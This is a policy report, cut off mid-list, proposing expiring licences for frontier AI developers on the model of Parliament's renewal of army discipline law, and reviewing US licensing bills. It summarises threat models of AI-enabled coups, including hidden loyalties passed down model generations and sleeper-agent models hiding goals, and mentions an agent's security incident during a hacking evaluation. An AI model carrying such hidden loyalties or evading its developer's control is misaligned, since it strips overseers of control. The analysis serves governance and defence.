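# Expiring licences for frontier AI developers, modelled on Parliament's renewal of the army

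## How did Parliament make the army depend on renewed consent?

An expiring licence is permission that ends on a set date unless someone renews it. For artificial intelligence, it would let a company build the most capable systems for a few years at a time, with fresh approval from a legislature needed to continue. Britain has governed its army in roughly this way since 1689. The statutes that let officers punish soldiers under military law expire at short intervals, and the government has to ask Parliament for more time. Both cases raise the old worry about standing armies, that a few people in command of a decisive force might use it to take or keep power without anyone's consent.

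### The threat from insiders

In 2025 Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, published *AI-Enabled Coups* by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. The paper points out that a dictator still needs soldiers who will fight and officials who will turn up to work, and that this need spreads power around. It argues that AI that outperforms human experts could take over those jobs, and that its makers could train it to obey one person.

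They see several routes from there to a coup. A head of state could fill the army or the civil service with AI systems that answer only to the leader. A chief executive who had replaced most of the staff with obedient AI could order those systems to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models. Each generation would pass it on to the next, until models with that loyalty were running military equipment. Or a small group could keep the best models for itself and use them for weapons design, hacking and political strategy. The plotters might not need to control all of a country's forces, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept everyone else from intervening.

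Executives, staff or officials whose position gives them control of a developer's models are best placed to do this. Much of what these insiders might do would count as internal deployment (the use of models inside the company that developed them, including models it has never released), which a regulator who looked only at public products would miss.

None of this has happened. The argument concerns AI far more capable than the systems that existed when the paper was written in April 2025, though according to the paper, many researchers and industry leaders thought AI might plausibly surpass human experts within five or ten years. Some of the routes also depend on governments and armies first putting AI into key positions. The paper's most concrete evidence is for hidden loyalty, because researchers had already built demonstration "sleeper agents", models that conceal a goal until they get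 a chance to act on it.

Forethought's remedies include rules against helping with coups, audits for hidden loyalties, wider sharing of the best capabilities and closer government oversight. Forethought admits that a powerful leader might strip many of these away on the path to seizing power. Its summary does not include expiring licences, which would lapse unless the leader could get other people to renew them, whereas an ordinary safeguard lasts only until the leader manages to remove it.

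### AI and licensing terms

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Laws usually identify these companies by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A compute threshold is the amount above which legal duties, or a licence requirement, apply. Training produces model weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model, so it can remain in use after funding stops, whereas a regiment goes home when its pay stops.

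A licensing statute is the Act that empowers somebody to grant licences, as distinct from the licence that one company holds. Revocation withdraws a licence during its term, normally for a stated breach, so somebody has to find fault and be ready to defend the finding. A licence lapses, without any finding of fault, if it is not renewed by its expiry date. A sunset clause makes a whole statute or power lapse in the same way.

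The statute behind the army's discipline expires unless Parliament renews it, so the army is, strictly, subject to a sunset clause rather than a licence. Anyone applying this model to AI therefore has to decide early whether each company's licence should expire, the licensing statute should, or both.

### What Parliament did in 1689

James II had kept a large army in peacetime without Parliament's agreement. After he fled in 1688, Parliament wrote its objection into the settlement with his successors, William III and Mary II. The Bill of Rights declared that "raising or keeping a standing army within the kingdom in time of peace" was against the law unless Parliament consented. (Official documents date the Bill to 1688, because the session that passed it opened in what the calendar of the day still counted as that year.)

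The clause in the Bill of Rights set no time limit, so Parliament could have satisfied it by consenting once, permanently. The time limit came from a separate statute, the Mutiny Act, which Parliament passed to deal with a gap in ordinary law.

In peacetime, English law treated a soldier much like anyone else. If he struck his colonel, a jury would try him for assault. Parliament had condemned martial law in peacetime in the Petition of Right of 1628, so a commander who had a mutineer shot could face a murder charge. This was tolerable as long as soldiers obeyed. In March 1689 a regiment at Ipswich, under orders to go abroad, declared for James II instead, and Parliament passed the first Mutiny Act within weeks.

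The Act let courts martial try soldiers for mutiny, sedition and desertion, and sentence them to death. Its preamble justified this by the need for "more exemplary and speedy punishment" than the usual forms of law allowed. The Act lasted only about seven months, until 10 November 1689, and most of its successors lasted around a year.

When a Mutiny Act expired, only the power to try and punish soldiers by court martial lapsed. Officers held their commissions from the Crown, and the Commons voted the money for pay separately. The regiments, barracks and chain of command remained, but an officer whose men refused an order could not have them tried by court martial. A king who wanted a reliable army, above all in wartime, therefore had to keep calling Parliament. He also needed Parliament to vote money each year, so it is hard to say how much the Mutiny Act achieved alone.

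After the war with France ended in 1697, Parliament let the Mutiny Act expire in April 1698 and did not replace it for several years. The army continued to exist without the Act. Parliament made it much smaller through separate decisions to disband troops and fund fewer of them, and the soldiers who remained kept their pay and their officers. This single case comes from peacetime, when mutiny was less dangerous, so it cannot settle how an army would fare if the Act lapsed during a war.

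### The rule today

Since the 1950s Parliament has had to pass an Armed Forces Act every five years, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Armed Forces Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026). It now renews the Armed Forces Act 2006, which replaced separate disciplinary regimes for the navy, the army and the air force. The 2006 Act makes it an offence to disobey a lawful command. Commanding officers can punish low-level offences after a summary hearing. The Court Martial, in which a civilian judge sits with three or six lay members, can try any service offence.

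Under section 382 of the *Armed Forces Act 2006*, as replaced by the *Armed Forces Act 2021*, the 2006 Act expires one year after the passing of the 2021 Act. Ministers can postpone the expiry by an Order in Council, a formal order that the monarch makes on their advice. Each order can add no more than a year, and both Houses must first approve a draft. No order can extend the Act beyond the end of 2026. A five-year cycle therefore takes one Act and four orders.

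The UK Parliament's *Armed Forces Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* (2026), a paper for the committee that examines the powers bills give to ministers, defends the use of annual orders between Acts as a compromise. Without the orders, Parliament would have to either pass a full Act every year, a significant burden on everyone involved, or consider the subject less often. The memorandum also treats renewal of the 2006 Act as the way the Bill of Rights principle now takes effect, so the link between the old ban and the modern timetable is the government's own account of the law.

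If the 2006 Act did expire, the effect on command would be much as it was in the 1690s. Members of the armed forces have no contracts of employment. They have a duty to obey lawful commands, and the Act provides the powers to enforce it. Without the Act they would still owe allegiance to the King, but commanding officers and the Court Martial would have no power to punish anyone for refusing an order or for any other misconduct.

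A lapse would disrupt more today than under the original arrangement because, as the Ministry of Defence notes, the 2006 Act covers enlistment, pay and complaints as well as discipline. Ministers separately ask Parliament to approve a maximum number of personnel for each service.

A renewal is due this month. Lord Coaker, a defence minister, told the Lords in July 2025 that the present Act would expire on 14 December 2026 (Parallel Parliament, *Armed Forces Act 2006 (Continuation) Order 2025 Debate*, 2025). Section 382 seems to allow one more order, but it could extend the Act only to 31 December, 17 days later. The government introduced the next Armed Forces Bill in January 2026, and the Commons finished considering it on 22 June.

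By 21 October the Bill had reached its report stage in the Lords, where peers defeated the government by 259 votes to 173 over housing standards for single personnel, according to Forces News' *Armed Forces Bill*. It still needed a third reading there, agreement between the two Houses on amendments, and royal assent. Whether it has received royal assent is unconfirmed as of 5 December 2026. The 2006 Act will run for another year after the Bill becomes law, and yearly orders could then extend it to the end of 2031 at the latest.

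The housing vote is a small example of how a deadline gives members of both Houses a regular chance to attach other demands to a Bill the government must pass. They may or may not also use that chance to ask whether the army deserves its powers, and this affects how any copy of the scheme would work.

### What a copy for AI would need

There are proposals to license AI developers, including some in bills, but none is known to be openly modelled on the renewal of the army. The features below are therefore this report's interpretation of the British arrangement, not a published proposal. The comparison is also imperfect because the army belongs to the state, while frontier developers are mostly private companies. Parliament designed the renewal requirement to restrain a king, but a licence would have to restrain executives and any officials who might want control of the companies' models.

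With that allowance made, four features seem to do the work:

1. A fixed end date that the holder of the power cannot move. Ministers can ask for another year of the 2006 Act, but no order can take them past the five-year limit. For that they need a new Act, which Parliament can amend or refuse.

2. Lapse by default. If Parliament does nothing, the power ends, and nobody has to prove that a general has misbehaved. This depends on a point that is easy to overlook. The ban on keeping a peacetime army without consent is permanent and sits in the Bill of Rights, while the temporary powers sit elsewhere. Suppose an AI licensing statute contained the ban on unlicensed development and then expired as a whole. The ban would go too, and the companies would be freer after the lapse than before it.

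3. Loss of enforceable command, with the institution left standing. A Parliament that could only choose between renewing the army and abolishing it would renew it every time, and everyone would know that in advance. Losing courts martial is serious enough to make a government come back and limited enough that Parliament could, at least once, let it happen. The equivalent for a company is not obvious. Soldiers may refuse orders when nobody can punish them, whereas an AI model needs no court martial to keep it obedient, so what counts as discipline inside a frontier developer has to be worked out separately.

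4. A legislature that must act. Both Houses have to approve each yearly order, and every fifth year they have to pass a Bill. A minister's signature is not enough, and neither is a regulator's. The people who command the force have to ask for more time from a body they do not command, which is also why the device is only as good as that body's independence.

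## Which licences for frontier AI have been proposed, and do any expire?

Since 2023, American politicians and campaigners have proposed at least half a dozen schemes under which a frontier developer would need the government's permission, or something close to it, for some of its work. No known scheme would give a company a fixed-term licence that ends unless a legislature renews it. A few contain expiry dates, but most of these end the government's own powers and so leave the company freer, whereas the lapse of the Mutiny Act took a power away from the army's commanders.

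### Proposals from 2023 and 2024

Licensing had support from industry at first. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate committee in May 2023 that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability. He said the agency should be able to take licences away, but he did not propose that they expire.

Markus Anderljung and colleagues set out the reasoning that July in *Frontier AI Regulation*. New abilities can appear in a model without warning. Safeguards on a released model are hard to make reliable, and if its weights are stolen or published, they can reach people nobody regulates. Penalties after the event may therefore come too late. The paper recommended safety standards, registration and reporting, and some means of enforcement, possibly licences to train or deploy a model.

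In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a one-page framework for an AI law. An independent oversight body would license companies that developed "sophisticated general purpose" models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, a company would have to manage risks, test models before deployment, govern its data and report incidents. The framework did not specify a compute threshold or how long a licence would last.

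Two longer proposals followed in 2024, and neither became law. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, published a model bill that would have sorted AI systems into tiers of concern and required permits from a new federal agency for the higher tiers. In December, Senator Mitt Romney and colleagues from both parties introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, which would have set up an office in the Commerce Department to review whether frontier models could help with weapons and cyberattacks.

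*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a federal government that had by then turned against state attempts to regulate frontier AI. It also describes an emerging consensus on a milder approach, in which companies would write and publish safety frameworks. This kind of disclosure requires no licence, so there is nothing to renew.

### ControlAI's three licences

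The campaign group ControlAI kept to the older idea. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes an American regulator with three kinds of licence:

- A training licence, for any developer that wants to train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP. The applicant has to submit plans for managing risk, including how it would shut a dangerous system down.
- A compute licence, for cloud providers and data centres that can perform more than 10^17 FLOP per second. The holder has to track its hardware and know who its customers are.
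- An application licence, for developers who build on a licensed model. They declare what the product is for, and approval is automatic if it closely resembles something already licensed.

A data centre running at exactly 10^17 FLOP per second would need 10^8 seconds, a little over three years, to reach 10^25 FLOP. The compute licence would therefore cover sites too small to train a licensable model on their own in any commercially useful time, which makes sense if the worry is that a developer might spread one training run over several sites.

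Under ControlAI's proposal, a commission with members from both parties would run the regulator, and a separate board of experts could order a shutdown. The commissioners would serve staggered terms, but the proposal sets no term or renewal rule for the licences, so a company that passed once would apparently keep its licence until somebody took it away.

The proposal would also ban some things outright, including AI that surpasses humans at general tasks. According to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026), a Senate bill that Bernie Sanders unveiled in September 2026 would permanently outlaw superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry. A permanent ban is hard to reconcile with expiring licences, which are based on the idea that a legislature may reasonably grant a licence and later refuse to renew it.

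### A testing programme with a possible end date

Hawley and Blumenthal followed up in 2025 with the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that developers above a compute threshold would have to submit their models before putting them on the market. The bill's stated purpose is to give Congress evidence for later decisions about oversight, and it does not itself create a licence.

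Within 360 days the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight. The U.S. Senate text requires the plan to recommend standards, certification procedures and "licensing requirements", all based on the test results. MIRI, an institute that thinks superintelligence could well be catastrophic, says in its commentary *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* that the options for preventing or managing superintelligence even include nationalisation.

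Under the bill, the Energy Secretary would need Congress's approval to change the definition of the systems covered. This is a real check on officials, but if Congress does nothing, the old definition stays in force, even if it is badly out of date. By contrast, the law authorising the army expires unless Parliament renews it.

The programme also seems to end seven years after enactment unless Congress renews it. If so, this is the closest any federal AI bill comes to the Mutiny Act's timetable, but it would restrain the regulator instead of developers. Once the programme ended, developers could keep building and selling without submitting to tests, so a company that disliked the tests could lobby Congress to delay renewal.

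### The original FRONTIER Act

The original *FRONTIER Act* (2026) came closer in form to an expiring permission. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026 with four cosponsors. According to the LessWrong essay *Congress moves at tech pace*, it grew out of a longer discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which was then seven weeks old.

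The bill defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. A company is a "large" frontier developer if it has trained or begun training such a model and, over the previous 36 months, has taken more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Starting a year after enactment, no large developer could "develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" without a current disclosure statement on file at the Commerce Department. It would have to renew the statement every year.

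Although this resembles a yearly licence, the bill gives officials no ground for rejecting the statement, which contains the company's name, addresses, main owners and contact details. A developer renews by filing again and paying a fee. If it doesn't file, it owes $10,000 a day, or about $3.7 million a year, which is roughly 1 per cent of what even the smallest covered company spends on AI development. The Attorney General could also ask a court to order the company to comply, which it could do by filing the statement.

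The statement's ownership disclosures would still be useful to anyone designing a real renewal, because a legislature would want this information when deciding whether to renew a company's licence. A privately held developer has to name everyone who owns 5 per cent or more, or has done so in the past five years, and refile by the date of any transfer of ownership of a frontier model.

The bill provides for full licences, but for auditors rather than developers. These auditors, called independent verification organisations, are private bodies that assess a developer's safety practices. "Very large" developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire one. Before licensing an auditor, officials must find that it is independent of the industry and that its methods are good enough. They must revoke the licence if, among other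 things, technology has made those methods obsolete. The bill sets no term for the licence. An expiry date would have forced officials to check for obsolescence on a schedule instead of relying on somebody to notice it.

The emergency powers do have expiry dates. The Commerce Secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each time, by making a new finding. Congress would receive notice within three days of each order but would have no vote. These limits protect companies from an official who halts a model and then loses interest, and they are probably fair for an emergency power. They also make permission the default, because the Secretary must justify a restriction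 again every three months to keep it in place.

The bill covers internal use, but it would do less about insiders than that suggests. It defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and that has a cause on a short list. The list includes help with weapons, crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and a model evading its developer's control. A model that helps its developer's chief executive seize power, as instructed, is under both human oversight and its developer's control. Parts of such a plot, such as building a cyberweapon, might still qualify, but the plot as a whole might not. The definition also leaves out "lawful activity of the Federal Government".

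The parent draft contained another fixed term, a three-year ban that would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Its drafters were evidently comfortable using a sunset clause to limit federal power over the states.

### The bills of late 2026

The three leading bills share a structure, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in the newsletter Transformer. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would have frontier models evaluated, and the government could block dangerous ones. None of the three would override stronger state laws. A Senate draft reported as recently as September would have overridden them, while also creating a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would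 let Washington block unsafe models*.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the only proposal that Hashim and colleagues call a full licensing regime. Schiff announced it on 3 December 2026, in a press release carried by Targeted News Service. A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent verification organisations would do much of the checking.

The SAFE AI Act's sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline on 19 November and then a discussion draft. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal as well as external deployment, so a developer could not avoid scrutiny by keeping its best model for itself. Models would have to meet federal standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The regulator could also limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow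 and require human oversight of its research, which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to ban fully automated AI research. Most of this would start after 18 months, but the emergency powers would start almost at once.

In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Representative Sara Jacobs pledges that safety will never depend on "a company's promise". Under the outline, safety would depend heavily on the Commerce Secretary. The announcement does not suggest that Congress would have to revisit the issue by a set date.

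Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the lightest of the three, with no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined it.

The table compares the schemes. "No term stated" means that the document sets no term. "None known" means that published accounts of the bill mention no term, though its text may contain one.

| Proposal | What needs permission | Trigger | Who decides | Grounds for refusal | Term and renewal |
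|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework (2023) | Developing general-purpose or high-risk models | No number given | Independent oversight body | Inadequate testing, risk management, data governance or reporting | No term stated |
| Center for AI Policy model bill (2024) | Work on systems in the higher tiers | Tier of concern | New federal agency | Not known | None known |
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (2024) | Releasing a frontier model, subject to review | Frontier models | Commerce Department office | Weapons and cyber risks | None known |
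| ControlAI | Training, large data centres, applications | 10^25 FLOP; 10^17 FLOP per second; use of a licensed model | Independent commission | Failure to meet safety requirements | No term stated |
| Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Release, through compulsory testing | Compute threshold | Energy Department | No licence to refuse | Programme apparently ends after seven years unless Congress renews it |
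| FRONTIER Act, original (July 2026) | Developing, deploying or operating a frontier model | 10^26 operations, plus revenue and spending | Commerce Department receives the filing | None | One year; the company refiles |
| FRONTIER Act, revised (2026) | No prior approval known; government can block models | Advanced models | Commerce Department | Danger | None known |
| SAFE AI Act draft (2026) | Internal and external deployment | Frontier models | Commerce Department | Failure to meet federal standards, or unacceptable danger | None known |
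| MONITOR Act (2026) | Releasing an advanced model | Advanced models | Commerce Department | Not known | None known |

### Licensing without a licensing statute

The United States may already have a form of licensing that Congress never voted for. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 in the first week of June 2026. That week, two members of Congress, one from each party, described it in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) as a call for developers to submit frontier models voluntarily for a 30-day review.

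By December the arrangement looked less voluntary. Hashim and colleagues wrote that the MONITOR Act, with its compulsory approval, would in effect formalise what the administration was already doing. They reported that a White House body called the SI Force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-5.6 is by itself weak evidence that officials had a say over who got the model and when, because companies also stagger releases to manage demand or catch faults early.

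Whether this amounts to licensing depends on what happens to a company that declines the review. A developer that hopes for government contracts, or may need permission to export, might well treat a request as an instruction. But a company that refuses has broken no law, and a licensing system that nobody can legally enforce may not stop a developer determined to ignore it.

If it is licensing, it lacks most of what makes a licence tolerable. A rejected developer has no published test to meet and no obvious way to appeal. Congress has no part in the decision, and the order stays in force until a president withdraws it. The original FRONTIER Act would have curbed this by making its emergency procedure the only lawful way for any official, "including the President", to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. But an official could probably still have restricted a model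 by giving a different reason, such as export policy.

### Should the licence belong to the company or the model?

Most of the recent bills attach permission to a model. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for regulating the company instead. They argued that training compute is becoming a poor guide to what a model can do, since developers now get large gains from methods that a count of training operations measures poorly, such as letting a model compute for longer before it answers. They also argued that many of the risks come from a company's behaviour across all its work, including how it guards its research and uses models it has not released. They suggested that the law could identify which companies to regulate by something like their spending on AI research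 and development.

A term of years suits this approach much better than it suits a licence for a single model. A finished model's weights stay the same unless somebody changes them, and its developer will usually have a better model within months. A five-year licence would mostly outlast interest in the model. If the term were short enough to matter, renewals would be about as frequent as new releases and would add little to the approval that each release already needed.

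A company, however, outlasts its models. Its owners can sell, its chief executive can fall out with the board, and its power may grow a great deal between renewals. A hidden loyalty of the kind Forethought describes could also outlast any one model, so a regulator that tested each model separately might keep missing it. If the regulator reviewed the company periodically, it could ask who controls training and who can change the models' instructions. Parliament similarly renews the power to discipline the whole army and leaves the approval of individual regiments to others.

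Company licences could miss small developers, because if the cost of building a dangerous model falls, a small company could build one without spending enough to need a licence. The original FRONTIER Act would have made this worse by letting officials raise its thresholds but not lower them. Lawmakers could combine a company licence that expires every few years with a quicker check on each major model in between. That would cost more to run, but it seems better than relying on either alone.

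### The case against licensing at all

Many critics think the government could not run a licensing system. Licensing depends on reliable tests, and there is still no agreed test that shows a frontier model to be safe. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says that a proposed requirement to hold models back until they pass an assessment would bind only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity". CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release.

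The same document partly answers this objection. With only about five frontier labs to examine, the government might do the work itself faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors. Speed also matters less for a company licence renewed every few years than for a check on every release.

The lack of a reliable safety test is also less of a problem for a vote to renew an expiring licence than for a regulator's certificate. When Parliament renewed the army, members decided whether the country still consented to the army having its powers. They could do this without technical tests, and nobody had to certify that the army was safe. But a vote with no technical standard behind it is easier to cast for bad reasons, such as punishing a company for its politics.

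Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, pose a different problem. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), written partly in response to Anderljung and colleagues, the AI researcher and teacher Jeremy Howard argued that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never do harm, just as nobody can guarantee this of a computer or a pen. He argued that a regulator that demands such a guarantee will end up forbidding developers from publishing weights, leaving the most capable models to a few large companies and governments. Howard would rather regulate harmful uses.

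That objection is strong here because an expiring licence is meant to stop a small group from holding decisive technology alone, and a model that everyone can download gives insiders little advantage. One answer is to set the threshold so high that universities and small companies never meet it. Another is to accept that some abilities, such as substantial help with making a pandemic virus, are too dangerous to publish, even if keeping them secret means fewer people have them.

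Neither answer helps once a model's weights are public. Letting the licence lapse could stop the developer from training a successor, but it could not recall copies of the weights, and an American licence would not bind a publisher in another country. Expiring licences therefore work best on models that a company keeps to itself, which, fortunately, are also the models an insider would want.

The last main objection is about free expression. England once required a licence to print, under an Act of 1662 that Parliament renewed several times and then let lapse in 1695, six years after the first Mutiny Act. American courts have inherited a deep suspicion of any rule that requires official permission to publish. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court held that the government could not require a licence to publish encryption source code abroad, but it later withdrew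 the opinion for a rehearing, and the export rules changed before the case was resolved. If weights are like source code, a licence to release them may meet the same resistance, and an expiring one would be worse, since a publisher would have to stay on good terms with politicians to keep it.

Defenders can reply that weights are closer to a machine than to a pamphlet, since people use them rather than read them. It is uncertain how far American courts would accept that. It would be legally safer to license only the training of models in very large data centres and their use inside the company, which are industrial activities even if publishing the result is speech. The developer would then be free to publish any model it had lawfully trained, so separate rules would be needed to protect the public from dangerous releases.

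## What should a developer lose when its licence is not renewed?

A licence to build frontier AI would carry several rights, and the law could end only some of them when the licence expires, much as the lapse of the Mutiny Act ended courts martial but not the army. To choose which rights should end, a legislature has to work out which losses would weaken the company's insiders and which would mostly hurt everyone else.

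### The rights a licence could carry

The law could treat at least seven rights separately. For each right, the table shows whether losing it would restrain insiders, who else the loss would hurt, whether a later renewal could reverse it, and whether inspectors could check compliance. The entries are judgements, since no legislature is known to have tried this.

| Right | Restrains insiders? | Who else is hurt? | Reversible? | Checkable? |
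|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a training run above the threshold | Yes, but slowly; they keep existing models | Few people at first | Yes, apart from the delay | Fairly easily, since large runs need large sites |
| Finishing a run in progress | Yes, and sooner | Investors, mainly | Yes, from a saved copy | With access to the site |
| Internal deployment | Most directly | Staff, including safety and security teams | Yes | With difficulty |
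| Releasing new models | Hardly, and it may help them | Customers waiting for the model | Mostly | Easily |
| Serving existing models | Only by cutting revenue | Hospitals, firms and the public | Partly; some harm is permanent | Easily |
| Buying or renting compute | Slowly for buying, faster for renting | Suppliers; customers if demand grows | Yes, with a wait for supplies | Through sellers, if they know the real buyer |
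| Holding weights | Completely, if no copies survive | Everyone who uses the model | Only if somebody keeps a copy | Hardly at all |

Stopping new training is the best option overall. It hurts few outsiders, and a training run above the threshold needs a data centre big enough for inspectors to find. But insiders keep the models they already have. If those models are good enough to help with a coup, a ban on new training comes too late, so the law also needs to limit internal deployment.

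That limit would be much harder to police, because the same chips can serve customers in the morning and run the chief executive's private project in the afternoon. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose AI chips with built-in monitoring, but concede that even these could not establish who really benefits from a piece of work. To find that out, inspectors would need access logs and employees willing to talk to them.

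If a developer were allowed to finish any run it had already started, it could easily dodge the expiry date. A developer that expected to lose its licence could start an enormous run the week before. Stopping a run partway also needn't waste the work already done. Developers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model, so that they can resume after a hardware fault, and they could restart a stopped run in the same way.

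### Why ending only public release could backfire

Taking away a developer's right to release models is close to the worst choice for dealing with the threat from insiders. Politicians are still most likely to choose it, because they can see releases, and several of the bills before Congress focus on release.

Suppose a developer normally releases each model three months after it finishes training, so its staff are about three months ahead of its customers. If its licence lapses for a year and the developer loses only the right to release models, its staff can keep training and using new ones, and by the end of the year they will be about 15 months ahead. Rivals would narrow the gap by releasing their models. But if this developer was in the lead, people outside it might not have a model good enough to help them notice what its staff were doing, or defend against it.

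A model can also do harm without being released. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, announced that an autonomous AI agent had caused a security incident there. The agent combined OpenAI's GPT with a model that OpenAI had not yet released, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). OpenAI said that the incident happened during an internal evaluation of the models' hacking ability. A ban on release would not have prevented this accident, nor would it stop someone inside a developer from deliberately using an unreleased model to attack another company.

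A release ban costs the developer money, so an ordinary company would comply fairly quickly. But insiders who expected to take power soon, or who had a rich government as a customer, might not care about the lost money.

A better rule would require a developer to stop using a model internally no later than it stops releasing it to the public. In its simplest form, the rule would let staff use only what the company's customers can use, with the same safeguards. Engineers could still write code with the released models, and the company could still run its business, but no employee would have private access to a stronger model. The rule needs an exception for safety testing, since somebody has to examine unreleased models, and inspectors could watch those tests. It also assumes that staff, and the models themselves, would comply, which depends on the company's equivalent of military discipline.

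### When would a legislature carry out the threat?

An expiry date restrains a developer only if the developer believes that the legislature might really let it pass. Call the expected harm of renewing the licence H, and the cost of the lapse C. A legislature that weighs the two will refuse renewal only if

H > C

Cutting off everything makes C, the harm from refusing renewal, very large, because hospitals, banks and thousands of firms would lose a service they had built into their work. Stopping only new training makes C small. Suppose, in invented units, that C is 100 for the full cut-off and 5 for a halt to new training. A developer has misled inspectors about its internal use of a model, and legislators put the expected harm of renewing its licence at 20. If they can refuse only by cutting off everything, they will renew, and the developer knows it. They can credibly refuse if the lapse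 stops only new training, because refusing then does less harm than renewing.

The difference matters more when the evidence is weak, as evidence of a plot usually would be. H is the chance of a disaster multiplied by the damage it would do. If a coup would do 1,000 units of damage and refusing renewal would do 100, legislators would have to think a coup more than 10 per cent likely before they refused. If refusing would do only 5, a chance of just over 0.5 per cent would be enough.

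In June 2026 the Commerce Department put export controls on two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. The controls covered only foreign nationals, but Roll Call reports that Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later the same month. The argument implies that a shutdown will be short when C is large, and this one was, although Anthropic may simply have satisfied officials about the safeguards. C would presumably have been much larger if the models had not been new and hospitals had relied on them for a year.

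The episode also suggests that C depends partly on engineering, because a company that can't separate one group of users from another has to cut off all of them. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, would help. According to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), developers of the most powerful systems would have to be able to throttle or suspend them as well as shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, could order a slowdown or a shutdown. A developer could owe up to $20 million a day for ignoring a shutdown order, and up to $2 million for failing to maintain a kill switch. The Act is meant for emergencies rather than lapsed licences, but a developer that had built these controls could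 also use them to wind down in stages.

The comparison of H with C leaves out several things. The most important is that a lapse may not prevent all of the harm. If it prevents a fraction r, legislators should refuse when

rH > C

Suppose that a halt to training prevents 30 per cent of the harm (H) and a full cut-off prevents 90 per cent. The halt is then worth imposing once H passes about 17, and the full cut-off once H passes about 111. Above about 158, the cut-off is the better of the two, because the extra harm it prevents (0.6H) exceeds the extra loss it causes (95). The threat of a halt is therefore believable over a much wider range of misconduct, but a halt is too weak for the worst cases. This is a reason to make the halt automatic when a licence lapses and leave the cut-off of existing services to a separate vote.

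The developer also partly controls C. A company that persuades hospitals, the tax office and the army to depend on it makes it harder to refuse renewal. Regulators could counter this by requiring important customers to keep a tested alternative.

Politicians will also weigh factors that a simple calculation leaves out, such as jobs in their districts, donors, and the fear that a Chinese rival will use the pause to catch up. Even a halt in training raises that fear, which grows with every month of delay. If AI is improving quickly, six months without training might ruin a developer, so calling the loss small fits the first few weeks better than a long lapse.

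On the other hand, a legislature may want to refuse renewal even when C exceeds H, because other developers will then take the next deadline more seriously. The formula also treats non-renewal as a decision, but a licence can lapse because lawmakers were busy and missed the date. A low C makes such an accident easier to survive.

### Ending access to compute

A ban on training has little effect if the developer can ignore it. Training above the threshold needs a great deal of computing power, so the law could enforce the ban through the companies that supply that power.

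Cloud providers could enforce part of the ban. A legislature could tie the customer checks in ControlAI's compute licence to an expiry date by keeping a public register of current licences. A provider would check the register before renting a customer more than a set amount of computing power, and again at intervals during a long job. A developer whose licence had lapsed might try to rent smaller amounts from several providers through companies with different names. To catch this, providers would have to report large customers to a single regulator, which could add up the totals and find out who owned the companies.

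Limits on chip purchases are simple but slow to take effect. A developer that cannot buy chips still has the ones in its data centres, so it loses little more than the ability to expand and to replace old chips. The limit matters most when a licence lapses for a long time.

The third method is to sell chips that stop working unless they receive a fresh digital licence. Researchers call this offline licensing. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, describes a version that relies on firmware, the control software built into a chip. The licence here belongs to one chip, and it is separate from the developer's own licence, though a regulator could refuse the first when the second had lapsed. The cycle runs as follows:

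1. The regulator creates a small file that identifies one chip, carries a licence number, and allows a fixed number of clock cycles (the ticks that pace a chip's work). The regulator signs the file with a secret cryptographic key.
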